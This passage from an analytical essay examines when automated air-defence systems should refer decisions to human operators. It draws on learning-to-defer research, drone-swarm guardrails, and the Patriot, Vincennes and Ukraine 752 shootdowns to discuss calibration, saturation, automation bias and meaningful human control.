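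Researchers in other fields study the same choice under the name "learning to defer", where software either answers a question or passes it to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Defer or Not to Defer* with language models answering mathematical and medical questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers was used as its confidence. The software then accepted the answer or sent the question to an expert, who might already have a queue.

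On the medical questions, the confidence score was nearly useless. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent. When fewer agreed, accuracy barely changed with the score. A stop triggered by low confidence would have missed many errors, because in those cases all 20 answers were the same and wrong.

Saketos and colleagues measured each method's extra loss compared with a rule that knew the models' true accuracy at every level of confidence. On the medical questions, a version that treated the confidence score as calibrated had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of their best method. On the mathematical questions, where the score was more informative, it did about as well as one of their learning methods. The lesson for air defence is to check a classifier on the kind of objects it will face, since good calibration on one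 kind of case is little evidence of good calibration on another.

Their software also had to learn from incomplete evidence, because it received feedback on an answer only if it had sent the question to an expert. A version that relied on simple averages could overestimate its accuracy after a few early successes, stop sending questions and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoided this by assuming poor accuracy until the evidence showed otherwise. An air defence system that fires at every "confident" track over the sea could have the same problem, because the wreckage sinks and nobody learns what the target was. Checking a few "confident" tracks on quiet nights would give the designers some evidence.

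The study tested small language models on written questions and assumed that experts are always right. An operator under attack can be wrong, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists over-reliance on imperfect experts among the risks of any system that defers decisions to them.

### Unfamiliar objects

A classifier can give an unfamiliar object a high confidence score. If its only labels are drone, bird and aircraft, it has to divide its probability among those three, so it might label a balloon a drone with 97 per cent confidence. CBS News reports that the laser in Texas had earlier targeted a party balloon mistaken for a drug cartel's drone, although ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) attributes the balloon account to one unnamed source.

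The software could instead give several labels. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. The system accepts the model's answer if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise picks an expert suited to the case. For the forty-first object, the set might be "attack drone or light aircraft", so the operator would know what to check.

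The 95 per cent rate holds only if new cases resemble the ones the designers used to set up the method. Recordings from quiet months do not resemble a mass attack, and they contain no drone types that appear later. The rate is also an average over all objects. If one track in 100 is a light aircraft, the software could leave out the right label for every light aircraft and still include it for 99 per cent of tracks. Designers therefore need to check the rate separately for the rare harmless aircraft that the stop is supposed to protect.

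A separate test for unfamiliarity can also trigger a stop. It measures how far an object's speed, size and movement are from anything in the training data. A balloon drifting with the wind would trigger a stop even if the classifier labelled it a drone with high confidence. But a new type of attack drone would also trigger one, so in a large raid of new drones the test would refer all of them to a human operator.

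### Guardrails for search-and-rescue drones

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) combines several triggers in one design, built for drones that search for missing people, not for air defence. A language model interprets clues the drones find, such as clothing, and the system decides whether to change the search. Five "guardrails" limit what the system can do without a person.

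One of these depends on how evenly probability is spread over five search strategies, which the researchers measure as entropy. In one example, searching the region around the person's last known position has a probability of 65 per cent. Entropy is low, so a drone needs human approval to switch away from that strategy. In another example, four strategies have 21 to 23 per cent each and the fifth has 12 per cent. Entropy is high, so a drone may switch among the leading four without approval if it notifies the operator.

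The drones therefore get more freedom when the system is less certain. This makes sense for a search, because the four strategies are about equally good and a drone that tries the wrong one can turn back. The same rule would be dangerous in air defence, because a shot cannot be undone and an even split between "drone" and "helicopter" in the classifier's output gives no good reason to choose either.

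The second guardrail weighs the resources an action would use against its likely value. A drone may take a two-minute detour to look at a red object in a tree without asking, but a person or the central planner must approve more demanding detours. The third uses three language-model "advocates", which check each plan for safety, ethical and legal problems and pass it to a person if they cannot agree. The fourth is human supervision, both before a decision and while the drones carry it out.

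The last guardrail is a set of hard limits that the language model's reasoning cannot override, such as a minimum altitude, a battery reserve and areas the drones may not enter. This guardrail transfers most easily to air defence because planners already use fixed limits of this kind.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the design in simulation with seven types of missing person, 20 clues and three locations. In one simulated search for a lost girl, a red hat by a lake made a water search look more promising, but not by enough for the system to switch without approval. It alerted the operator, who confirmed the change, and a drone found the girl on the shore. They report that the system behaved as they expected, but they had set many of its probabilities by judgement and had not yet compared it with ordinary search methods. The test does not show how often the guardrails would stop a bad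 decision or delay a good one.

The language model's speed is another obstacle. Each step that used it took 30 to 45 seconds, so five reasoning steps in a row would take 150 to 225 seconds. The depot's crew has 200 seconds to decide about a slow drone and roughly 27 seconds for a fast one.

### When many triggers trip at once

One objection to all these triggers is that a mass attack trips them together, because tracks cross, smoke hides targets from the cameras, and friendly aircraft leave their planned routes. If each of the five triggers that concern the object itself trips on 2 per cent of tracks on a quiet night, independently of the others, about 10 per cent of tracks trip at least one. If an attack raises each trigger's rate to 10 per cent, about 41 per cent do. That would be 25 of 60 drones, but the depot's operator can check only 20.

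The system could refer only tracks that set off two triggers, which would reduce the number of referrals to about five. But it would then fire at a friendly aircraft that set off only one.

An attacker may also create confusion on purpose. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) includes deception among the features of modern attacks. The attacker partly controls every trigger that depends on how an object looks or behaves, and can use this if hesitation helps it. Triggers that depend on the defender's own information, such as its flight plans, are harder to manipulate.

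Deception can also shift the referral sum towards firing by adding drones that look like harmless aircraft. Suppose ten tracks look confusing and one of them is a harmless aircraft, so *p* is 0.1. With *F* at 100*H*, the rule favours referral over firing even under saturation, by 6.0 to 0.63. If the attacker adds 90 confusing drones, *p* falls to 0.01 and the rule favours firing. A wrong shot is as dangerous to the harmless aircraft as before, but the stop no longer protects it because more attackers now resemble it.

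### Ranking the referrals

One reply to the objection is to refer only the tracks for which a person's judgement is worth most. Suppose 25 tracks have tripped a trigger and *F* is 100*H*. Five have a 4 per cent chance of being harmless and the other 20 a chance of 0.25 per cent, which makes an average of 1 per cent. An operator who receives all 25 is hurried and has the saturation values of *a* and *d*. With only five tracks, the operator has 40 seconds for each in a 200-second window, so the calm values may apply. If the battery has enough shots, the expected harm is:

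| What the system does | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Refers all 25 | 27.3*H* |
| Fires at all 25 | 25.0*H* |
| Refers five at random and fires at 20 | 21.2*H* |
| Leaves the five most doubtful alone and fires at 20 | 9.8*H* |
| Refers the five most doubtful and fires at 20 | 7.7*H* |

Ranking tracks by doubt makes a large difference here. Most of the gain comes from not firing automatically at the five most doubtful tracks, and asking the operator about them adds a smaller improvement.

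A referral list should begin with the tracks where the left side of the rule exceeds the right side by the most. A ranked list of threats, such as the one Palmas's program produces, begins instead with the most dangerous attackers. A person's check adds little if these are also the tracks most certain to be attackers.

Ranking also doesn't require calibrated probabilities, which can all be too high as long as their order is right. But the order can be wrong too. Saketos and colleagues found that, on the medical questions, the answers the ideal rule would send to an expert were not always the ones with the lowest confidence.

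The ideal rule in the same study compares the risk of accepting the software's answer with the full penalty for one more referral, including the delay to every later case. As the queue grows, the rule accepts answers that are less likely to be right and refers fewer to an expert. With the penalties used in the main experiment, it never refers an answer with more than about a 69 per cent chance of being right, even when the expert has no queue. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow. In the depot example, each referral raises *d* for the tracks behind it, so a system that treats *d* as fixed will refer too many.

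A better order of referrals would save few aircraft or targets in attacks where poor detection or slow defenders decide the outcome. Pandey and Muniraj distinguish these from attacks in which the choice of targets matters most.

### Sharing referrals among crews

A second crew could check some of the depot's tracks. If transferring them takes 30 seconds and the new crew needs another 20 to understand the situation, 150 of the 200 seconds remain, enough for 15 checks of 10 seconds each. With the first crew's 20 checks, that is enough to cover all 25 referrals. Against drones flying at 150 metres per second, time runs out before the second crew can begin checking.

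Which crew receives a track also matters. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this with pictures degraded by random noise and three groups of people who had labelled them. Software that learned which subjects each group labelled well consulted more accurate groups than a method that spread the pictures evenly. The researchers had created much of the difference between the groups by adding errors to their answers, so the gain with real crews could be smaller. An air defence network might similarly send possible helicopters to a crew in contact with the coastguard.

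The best crew can then become overloaded. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses this by learning who is good at what while limiting how much work each person or program receives. Its limits apply over the long run, so an air defence crew can be overwhelmed in three minutes and still have a low average for the night. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's performance as changing with the number of cases already handled. This captures why an operator's first referral may get a better answer than the fiftieth, but the workload count never goes down, so rest makes no difference in the model.

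Sharing decisions with neighbouring crews works best when the attack is concentrated on one place and those crews have time to spare. If every crew in the region is saturated, a transferred decision just waits in another crew's queue. If all the crews see the same mistaken track, a second crew may repeat the first one's error.

### Limits that load cannot relax

The referral rule allows less checking as an attack grows, so a large enough attack could leave no stops at all. A few absolute limits would prevent that. For example, they could forbid automatic fire at an aircraft that returns a valid encrypted friendly reply, or into a lane that airliners are using, however many drones arrive.

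The calculations support such limits when a wrong shot would be exceptionally harmful. If *F* is 1,000*H* and *p* is still 0.01, the expected harm is 10*H* from firing at once, 4.7*H* from referring the track to a saturated operator, and less than 1*H* from leaving it alone. Planners can work this out before an attack.

The battery can have only a few of these limits, because each one leaves targets it may not engage. If three of 60 drones happen to fly through the airliners' lane, the limit adds at most three leakers, but it could add 30 if the attacker learns where the lane is and sends 30 drones along it. Commanders can then close the lane and divert the airliners. Once the airliners have left, the limit protects nobody and can end. But an airliner flying at 200 metres per second needs 250 seconds to clear a lane 50 km long. That is longer than the crew has to decide about even a slow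 drone, so commanders have to order the lane closed before the depot's radar detects the attack.

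## Whether operators catch the system's mistakes

A veto can prevent a mistaken shot only if an operator notices that the computer is wrong. In two cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nobody noticed in time. US Army Patriot crews mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry.

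The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Tornado's descent also matched the computer's broad profile for such missiles, so the aircraft met every condition for the label. The crew believed the label and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

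The crew could have held fire, but nobody outside the battery was well placed to tell them to. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not receive the wider picture of the airspace. The investigators thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

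According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may cover different intervals, starting, for example, when the symbol first appeared or when the crew finished its checks, but neither source explains the basis for its figure.

A delay would probably have saved the aircraft even if the crew had learned nothing in the meantime. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have changed the Tornado's label as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting also meant letting what appeared to be a missile aimed at them come closer.

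The British summary does not give the battery's firing mode. It describes the crew as launching the missile, which could mean that they approved the shot or that they let an automatic one go ahead. Hawley blames both shootdowns partly on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference to this shot, because a crew that believed the label would have let the missile launch in either mode.

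Other accounts differ on what went wrong. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated reports that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft, but the inquiry found that it had followed the published speeds and heights. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also counted the transponder as a cause, but as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's software, rules, training or operation.

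### The F/A-18

Under the standby order issued after the loss of the Tornado, the system could not fire, even in automatic mode, until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

Ten days later, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile, heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing, and two interceptors were soon launched.

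Reporter Robert Riggs had spent time with the battalion before the shootdown. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, relies on unnamed sources for the event itself. His version, Central Command's and Hawley's disagree on important points:

| | Central Command | Hawley | Riggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operators saw | The jet, which they mistook for a missile | A false missile track caused by radar interference | The jet, shown as a missile launched in Iraq and aimed at the battery |
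| What the command centre ordered | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to ready, which the officer meant only as preparation | Launchers up to operate, which led to an automatic launch |

Accounts also differ on the crew's conduct. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not explain how. Hawley maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Recordings might have resolved some of the disagreement, but Riggs says none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

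If Hawley and Riggs are right about the order, the second look failed because the action that prepared the launchers also fired them. The standby rule ensured that a person would act before each launch, but that person could act without knowing it would cause a launch. The rule also didn't require anyone to check more than the label. Riggs's sources said the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. Another battery, about 100 miles farther back and with more time to look at its data, held fire on the second jet.

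In a third incident, no operator was watching. Government Executive reports that a crew had taken cover and left its Patriot running automatically when the radar misidentified an American F-16 and the system targeted it. The F-16 fired on the battery. Nobody was killed or injured, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

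### What two in eleven can show

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley reports that the Army considered this 18 per cent friendly fire rate unacceptable.

Eleven engagements are too few to show the long-run rate of mistakes. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. That interval may be too narrow, because the engagements were not independent. The units shared software, training and airspace, and commanders changed the rules after the first mistake.

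The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. Suppose the system mistakenly shoots down one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights. Over 40,000 flights it would shoot down two, and if the enemy fired nine missiles, two of the system's 11 engagements would be mistakes. If the enemy fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would be only about 0.2 per cent of its engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of a system's shots can be mistakes even if it misidentifies very few aircraft.

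The 18 per cent figure also does not measure how often operators catch a mistake, because it leaves out mistakes that did not end in a shot. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. In Kuwait, he saw an employee of Patriot's manufacturer burst into a command post, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy jet. If there were 300 false tracks and two led to shots, more than 99 per cent did not lead to a shot. Crews did not necessarily prevent a shot in all of those cases, since some tracks probably disappeared by themselves or threatened nothing that the battery was defending. Operators may still have caught many more mistakes than they missed, but nobody can calculate the rate without a record of the mistakes they caught.

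### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The board blamed the friendly fire on a chain of failures and identified three main shortfalls.

The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems also shared far less information than commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

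The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also expected future wars to be harder because operators would have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time. The added control would then matter more, because there would be more friendly aircraft to protect, but it would also be harder to use, because operators would have less time to think about each track.

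In 2004 the general in charge of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the "absolute trust in automation" he saw in Patriot crews. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. It concluded that the Army had, over many years, made such incidents almost inevitable.

Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but training did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 then convinced many users that they could trust the system. The Army trained crews through drills with known answers and often put inexperienced people at the most important consoles.

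Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recalls that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But he also says that researchers like him are good at foreseeing the kinds of error people will make, such as trusting a machine too much, and very poor at predicting how many errors there will be and when.

After the war, Hawley's team also observed a Patriot battalion that the Army prepared and tested in 2005 and 2006 with new software and a larger command post, both partly intended to prevent further friendly fire. According to Hawley, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links. The new equipment was therefore not enough by itself. Because the unit's training had also fallen short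 of its goals, the test cannot show whether a well-prepared crew would have made the equipment work.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can develop even in a careful operator, because a good machine is usually right.

Suppose the depot's computer labels 1,000 tracks hostile and is wrong about 10 of them. An operator who checks every label catches eight of those mistakes but also wrongly rejects 20 of the 990 real attackers. That operator makes 22 errors, two by missing the computer's mistakes and 20 by overruling it when it was right. An operator who accepted every label would make only 10. If the Army scores crews by the number of correct decisions, the crews will learn to stop checking.

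The two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, though. Checking prevents eight wrong shots but causes 20 leakers, so it is worthwhile if a wrong shot does more than two and a half times as much harm as a leaker. A crew is unlikely to learn this from experience, because on most nights agreeing with the computer is right.

Hawley and colleagues reviewed older research on how people use automated aids. Relying on an aid can make operators less attentive to information that contradicts it. In one set of experiments, more reliable aids did more harm when they failed. In others, trust recovered slowly after a failure, and people distrusted a machine with systematic faults until they learned the pattern.

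Crews can go from trusting the system too much to trusting it too little. Riggs reports that on the day after the F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot crew saw 15 missile symbols at once and did not believe any of them. His sources thought the symbols were friendly aircraft, so the crew was probably right. If the missiles had been real, the same disbelief could have led to many deaths.

Horowitz and Kahn studied how this trust varies between people in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described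 the adviser as highly competent.

If the same pattern holds for air defence crews, a short course that teaches operators what the software can do, but not how it fails, could make their judgement worse. The experiment cannot establish this, because it tested members of the public and compared people who already knew different amounts about AI instead of giving them different amounts of training. People who choose to learn about AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their trust.

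### Watching for something that rarely happens

Fading attention is a separate problem from trust. An operator who is willing to overrule the computer may still fail to notice the one track where it is necessary.

Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A shift at a Patriot console lasts much longer. The general who asked for the laboratory's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

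Most US Patriot crews had very little to do during the war in Iraq. Up to 40 units took part, and they engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. If a different unit had engaged each missile, more than three-quarters of the units would have had no real target during the war.

Keeping operators busy does not necessarily keep them alert. Designers sometimes require them to write a log, but an operator can copy a number from the screen without thinking about what it means. Shorter turns at the screen should help more. If the depot has two qualified people on a four-hour watch, they could swap every half hour, though each swap would require a short handover.

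A mass attack creates too much activity for an operator who may have been nearly idle until then. The depot's attack begins at two in the morning, perhaps after weeks of quiet nights, and the operator has forty-one tracks to deal with within a few minutes. Someone who has not been following the traffic must first work out what is normal. Research on automation suggests that people who have not been controlling a process detect faults and respond to them more slowly.

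### Skills that fade or never form

An operator needs some independent skill to recognise the computer's mistakes, but gets little practice if the computer normally does the work. Government Executive describes an Army briefing after the war that found this problem in Patriot crews. The Army had trained its control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

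Some operators had never acquired the skills. Hawley criticises the Army for training crews only until they could be certified and then moving them to other jobs before they became proficient. A person who has never identified aircraft without the computer cannot go back to doing it by hand. In the 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked whether automated industries were relying on the skills of people who had learned the work manually, and where their successors would learn it.

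Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, but only with faults that somebody knows how to reproduce. In Kuwait, the manufacturer's trainer told Patriot crews that he could not get the system to recreate the false missile tracks on their screens, so the crews could not practise telling these tracks from real ones, although they knew of the problem before the invasion began.

Unexpected events in training may still help with faults that nobody has seen before, because they teach a crew to test the computer's answer instead of remembering the right one. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises". An instructor could add a friendly aircraft that the computer labels hostile with high confidence, without warning the depot's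 crew.

### A display that repeats the error

Even an alert, skilled and sceptical operator can miss a mistake if the screen shows only the computer's conclusion. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. The symbol came from the same classification that had made the aircraft a target, so the crew could not use it to check whether the classification was right.

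Agreement between consoles can be just as misleading. Suppose each of two batteries mistakes a friendly jet for a missile once in 1,000 flights. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same jet once in a million flights. But if the errors come from shared software, both batteries may make the same mistake once in 1,000 flights. The second battery's report then gives no extra protection against the error, although the people who receive it may think it makes a mistake a thousand times less likely.

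This may explain part of the F/A-18 shootdown. Central Command found that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident that they faced a real missile. Its summary does not explain why they all misidentified the jet, so it is unclear to what extent their errors had a common cause.

Whether operators catch a wrong label also depends on what other information they check. If the computer had attached a missile symbol to the jet's own track, as Riggs's sources said, the speed reading could have exposed the mistake. If Hawley is right that interference had created a separate false track, that track might also have shown a missile's speed, and checking it would have made the wrong label seem correct. Only information from outside the radar, such as the Navy's knowledge of where its aircraft were, could reliably have revealed the error.

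More training does little to solve this problem if the crew has no other information to check. It could even make things worse, because a crew that had carefully checked three readings from the same faulty track would be more confident than one that had checked none.

### Has supervision become nominal?

Hawley and colleagues describe a basic contradiction in the operator's job, which researchers call the Catch-22 of supervisory control. Designers introduce automation because they think it can do the job better than people, and then expect people to recognise when it is wrong. Bode and Watts make a broader argument that, in some decisions, air defence operators no longer exercise real control. It has roughly six steps:

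1. Over several decades, militaries have given more and more of each engagement to computers.
2. Operators have therefore moved from active control to passive supervision.
3. The role left to them is small but "impossibly complex", because the systems are fast and complicated and demand too much of the people supervising them.
4. Human control is meaningful only if the person using the weapon understands how it selects targets, understands the situation and can question its choice.
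5. In some engagements operators cannot meet those conditions, so their control is meaningless even though they are present.
6. Militaries have come to accept this as normal, which undermines attempts to require meaningful control in a treaty.

The history supports the first two steps, and Hawley reaches similar conclusions from his years with Patriot. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In his experience, the military accepts little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting its requirement for "positive human control". His team used a stricter definition, under which a person has to reason about whether to fire, not just click "approve" to go along with the computer.

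The third step is too strong if it means that nobody could do the job. The battery that held fire on the second F/A-18 used the same kind of equipment but had more time. That suggests the difficulty depends on the circumstances, although one case cannot show how often a crew with more time would succeed.

The fourth step is a judgement about what should count as control. People who put more weight on rules that the crew has tested beforehand may accept an operator who understands less at the moment of firing. But an operator who is expected to catch the computer's mistakes needs to meet something like Bode and Watts's conditions, because otherwise the operator could catch them only by luck.

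The Tornado shootdown fits the fifth step well. The crew had learned to trust the classification, could not see the wider airspace and had at most about a minute to question it. But some of the causes were ordinary failures that the Army could have fixed, such as communications equipment that had not arrived. Supervision at that battery was in name only that night, but the case does not show that it has to be.

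Bode and Watts selected their detailed cases because the systems had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. Such cases are useful for learning how control fails, but they cannot show how often, because they leave out engagements in which an operator noticed a mistake and stopped the shot. The evidence can support Bode and Watts's claim, which is limited to specific targeting decisions. A claim that air defence operators in general have no real control would need a sample that also included engagements where operators stopped a mistaken shot.

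There is also some evidence against the last step. Hawley reported in 2017 that Patriot units still needed the US Air Force's permission for every shot, as they had since the second shootdown. This was a lasting increase in at least formal human control. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries have changed some practices, but argue that they have not reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. A distant headquarters that approves shots based on the same faulty track would not meet Bode and Watts's conditions either.

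### Training, outside information and less automatic fire

Hawley shares much of this pessimism but still supports highly automated air defence. He argues that crews can use it prudently if they accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from difficult cases when to trust it, and have equipment that designers have tested with real users from early on. Bode and Watts agree that operators need stringent training but do not think it can solve the whole problem.

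The evidence on training is mixed, partly because the Army adopted only some of what Hawley's team recommended. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the computer's labels. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training or kept crews in their jobs long enough to become experts. Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. This is evidence that small additions to a short course are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about what a much longer course would achieve.

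It is also unclear how much training could help in the time available. A well-trained operator may check a track in half the time a novice needs, but that would not help if the crew had only three seconds or if every reading came from the same bad data.

Information from outside the battery deals with that second difficulty. The British inquiry thought access to the wider air picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The US Army later added satellite radio links between Patriot battalions and higher headquarters. The Royal Air Force chief who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning to the Tornado for IFF failures. Both changes would help to catch a fault before a Patriot crew had to interpret a missing IFF reply.

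Outside information helps less if it arrives late. The larger command post that the Army tested in 2006 was meant to give its staff a better understanding of the airspace, but they also had to decide quickly enough.

A third remedy is to use automatic fire only when the threat requires it. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army advised operators not to use its automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less risk of confusing a target with a friendly aircraft. Hawley accepts that operators may have to use automatic mode against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because they could be overwhelmed if they insist on controlling every shot.

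A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose again that automatic fire would hit one friendly flight in 20,000, and that 40,000 flights are spread evenly over 30 days. A system always in automatic mode would shoot down two friendly aircraft on average. If commanders used that mode only during three hours of actual attack, about 170 flights would be exposed to it, and the expected loss would fall to less than 0.01 aircraft. Even if the confusion of an attack made mistakes ten times as likely, the figure would still be below 0.1. These totals assume that the crew makes no such mistakes during the rest of the month, when it decides on each shot itself.

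The difficulty is knowing when to switch modes. Drones that take an hour to arrive give commanders time to switch if someone detects them early. A ballistic missile may give a crew only seconds, so a crew that waits for the first one to appear before switching could miss it.

Commanders could avoid the switch by leaving automatic fire on for missiles and requiring approval for aircraft. That would not have protected either of the jets in 2003, because the operators and their systems had identified both as missiles. According to Hawley, the crew that fired on the F/A-18 was using an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Such a rule needs evidence of a missile attack that is independent of the target's label, such as a launch detected by a separate sensor. Someone also has to check that the evidence is independent. Riggs's sources said there was further confirmation of an enemy launch before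 the Patriot battery fired on the F/A-18, but he does not explain where it came from.

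## Mistakes people make when the decision is theirs

Limiting automatic fire to the heaviest attacks leaves most decisions to people, which is safer only if people decide well. Several of the worst mistakes in air defence began when a person ordered a shot or pressed a button. In other cases, people held fire or had no weapon ready as an attacker approached.

A crew may fail to detect an object, identify it correctly, or act on what it knows. A stop may give a crew time to correct a wrong identification, but it only delays a crew that is already slow to act.

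### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The aircraft appeared on radar at 10:17 and the ship's crew began radio warnings at 10:19, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. About five minutes later, Captain Will Rogers III ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

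The ship's officers thought they were facing an F-14 fighter on an attack run. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside the normal air corridor. The official investigation found that it was flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour, climbing, and inside the corridor.

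The crew also remembered an IFF reply in Mode II, a military code. Snopes reports that no console showed Mode II and that every console showed Mode III, which both military and civilian aircraft use.

The crew also mistook the aircraft's silence for a sign of hostility. The ship had called it four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one, but never on the air traffic control frequencies, where its pilot was most likely to be listening.

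Pentagon sources told Time, for *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, that sailors on the Vincennes had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat and passed faulty information to the captain. The ship's computer had the right altitude, but the crew gave him a wrong one. Almost the reverse happened in the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, when the crews believed a computer that was wrong.

Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. That is slightly longer than the depot's operator has for all the slow drones together, though Rogers was also directing a gun battle. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to recheck the altitude.

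The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the investigators attributed the mistakes to the "fog of war". Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said that the crew had not been negligent and that Iran bore much of the responsibility. Nobody was disciplined, and a memorandum published with Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) directed US Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. But Carlucci announced changes to the displays that show critical information on approaching targets, so the Pentagon did not treat the equipment's design as blameless.

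### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, air defence crews around Tehran were expecting a counterattack. Iran had nevertheless allowed scheduled flights to resume. A Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from the city's main airport at 6:12 a.m., and a Revolutionary Guards battery fired two missiles at the plane. All 176 people on board died.

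The battery was a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle. Its crew had moved it without realigning it properly, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees, according to Iran's first detailed account (Binnie, 2020).

An error of this kind can make an ordinary flight look like an attack. Suppose the depot's coast faces east and the crew misaligns the radar by 90 degrees. An airliner that has just taken off from an airport to the south then appears to the east, over the sea. The flight plan is correct, but nobody finds a match because they are looking for a flight in the wrong place.

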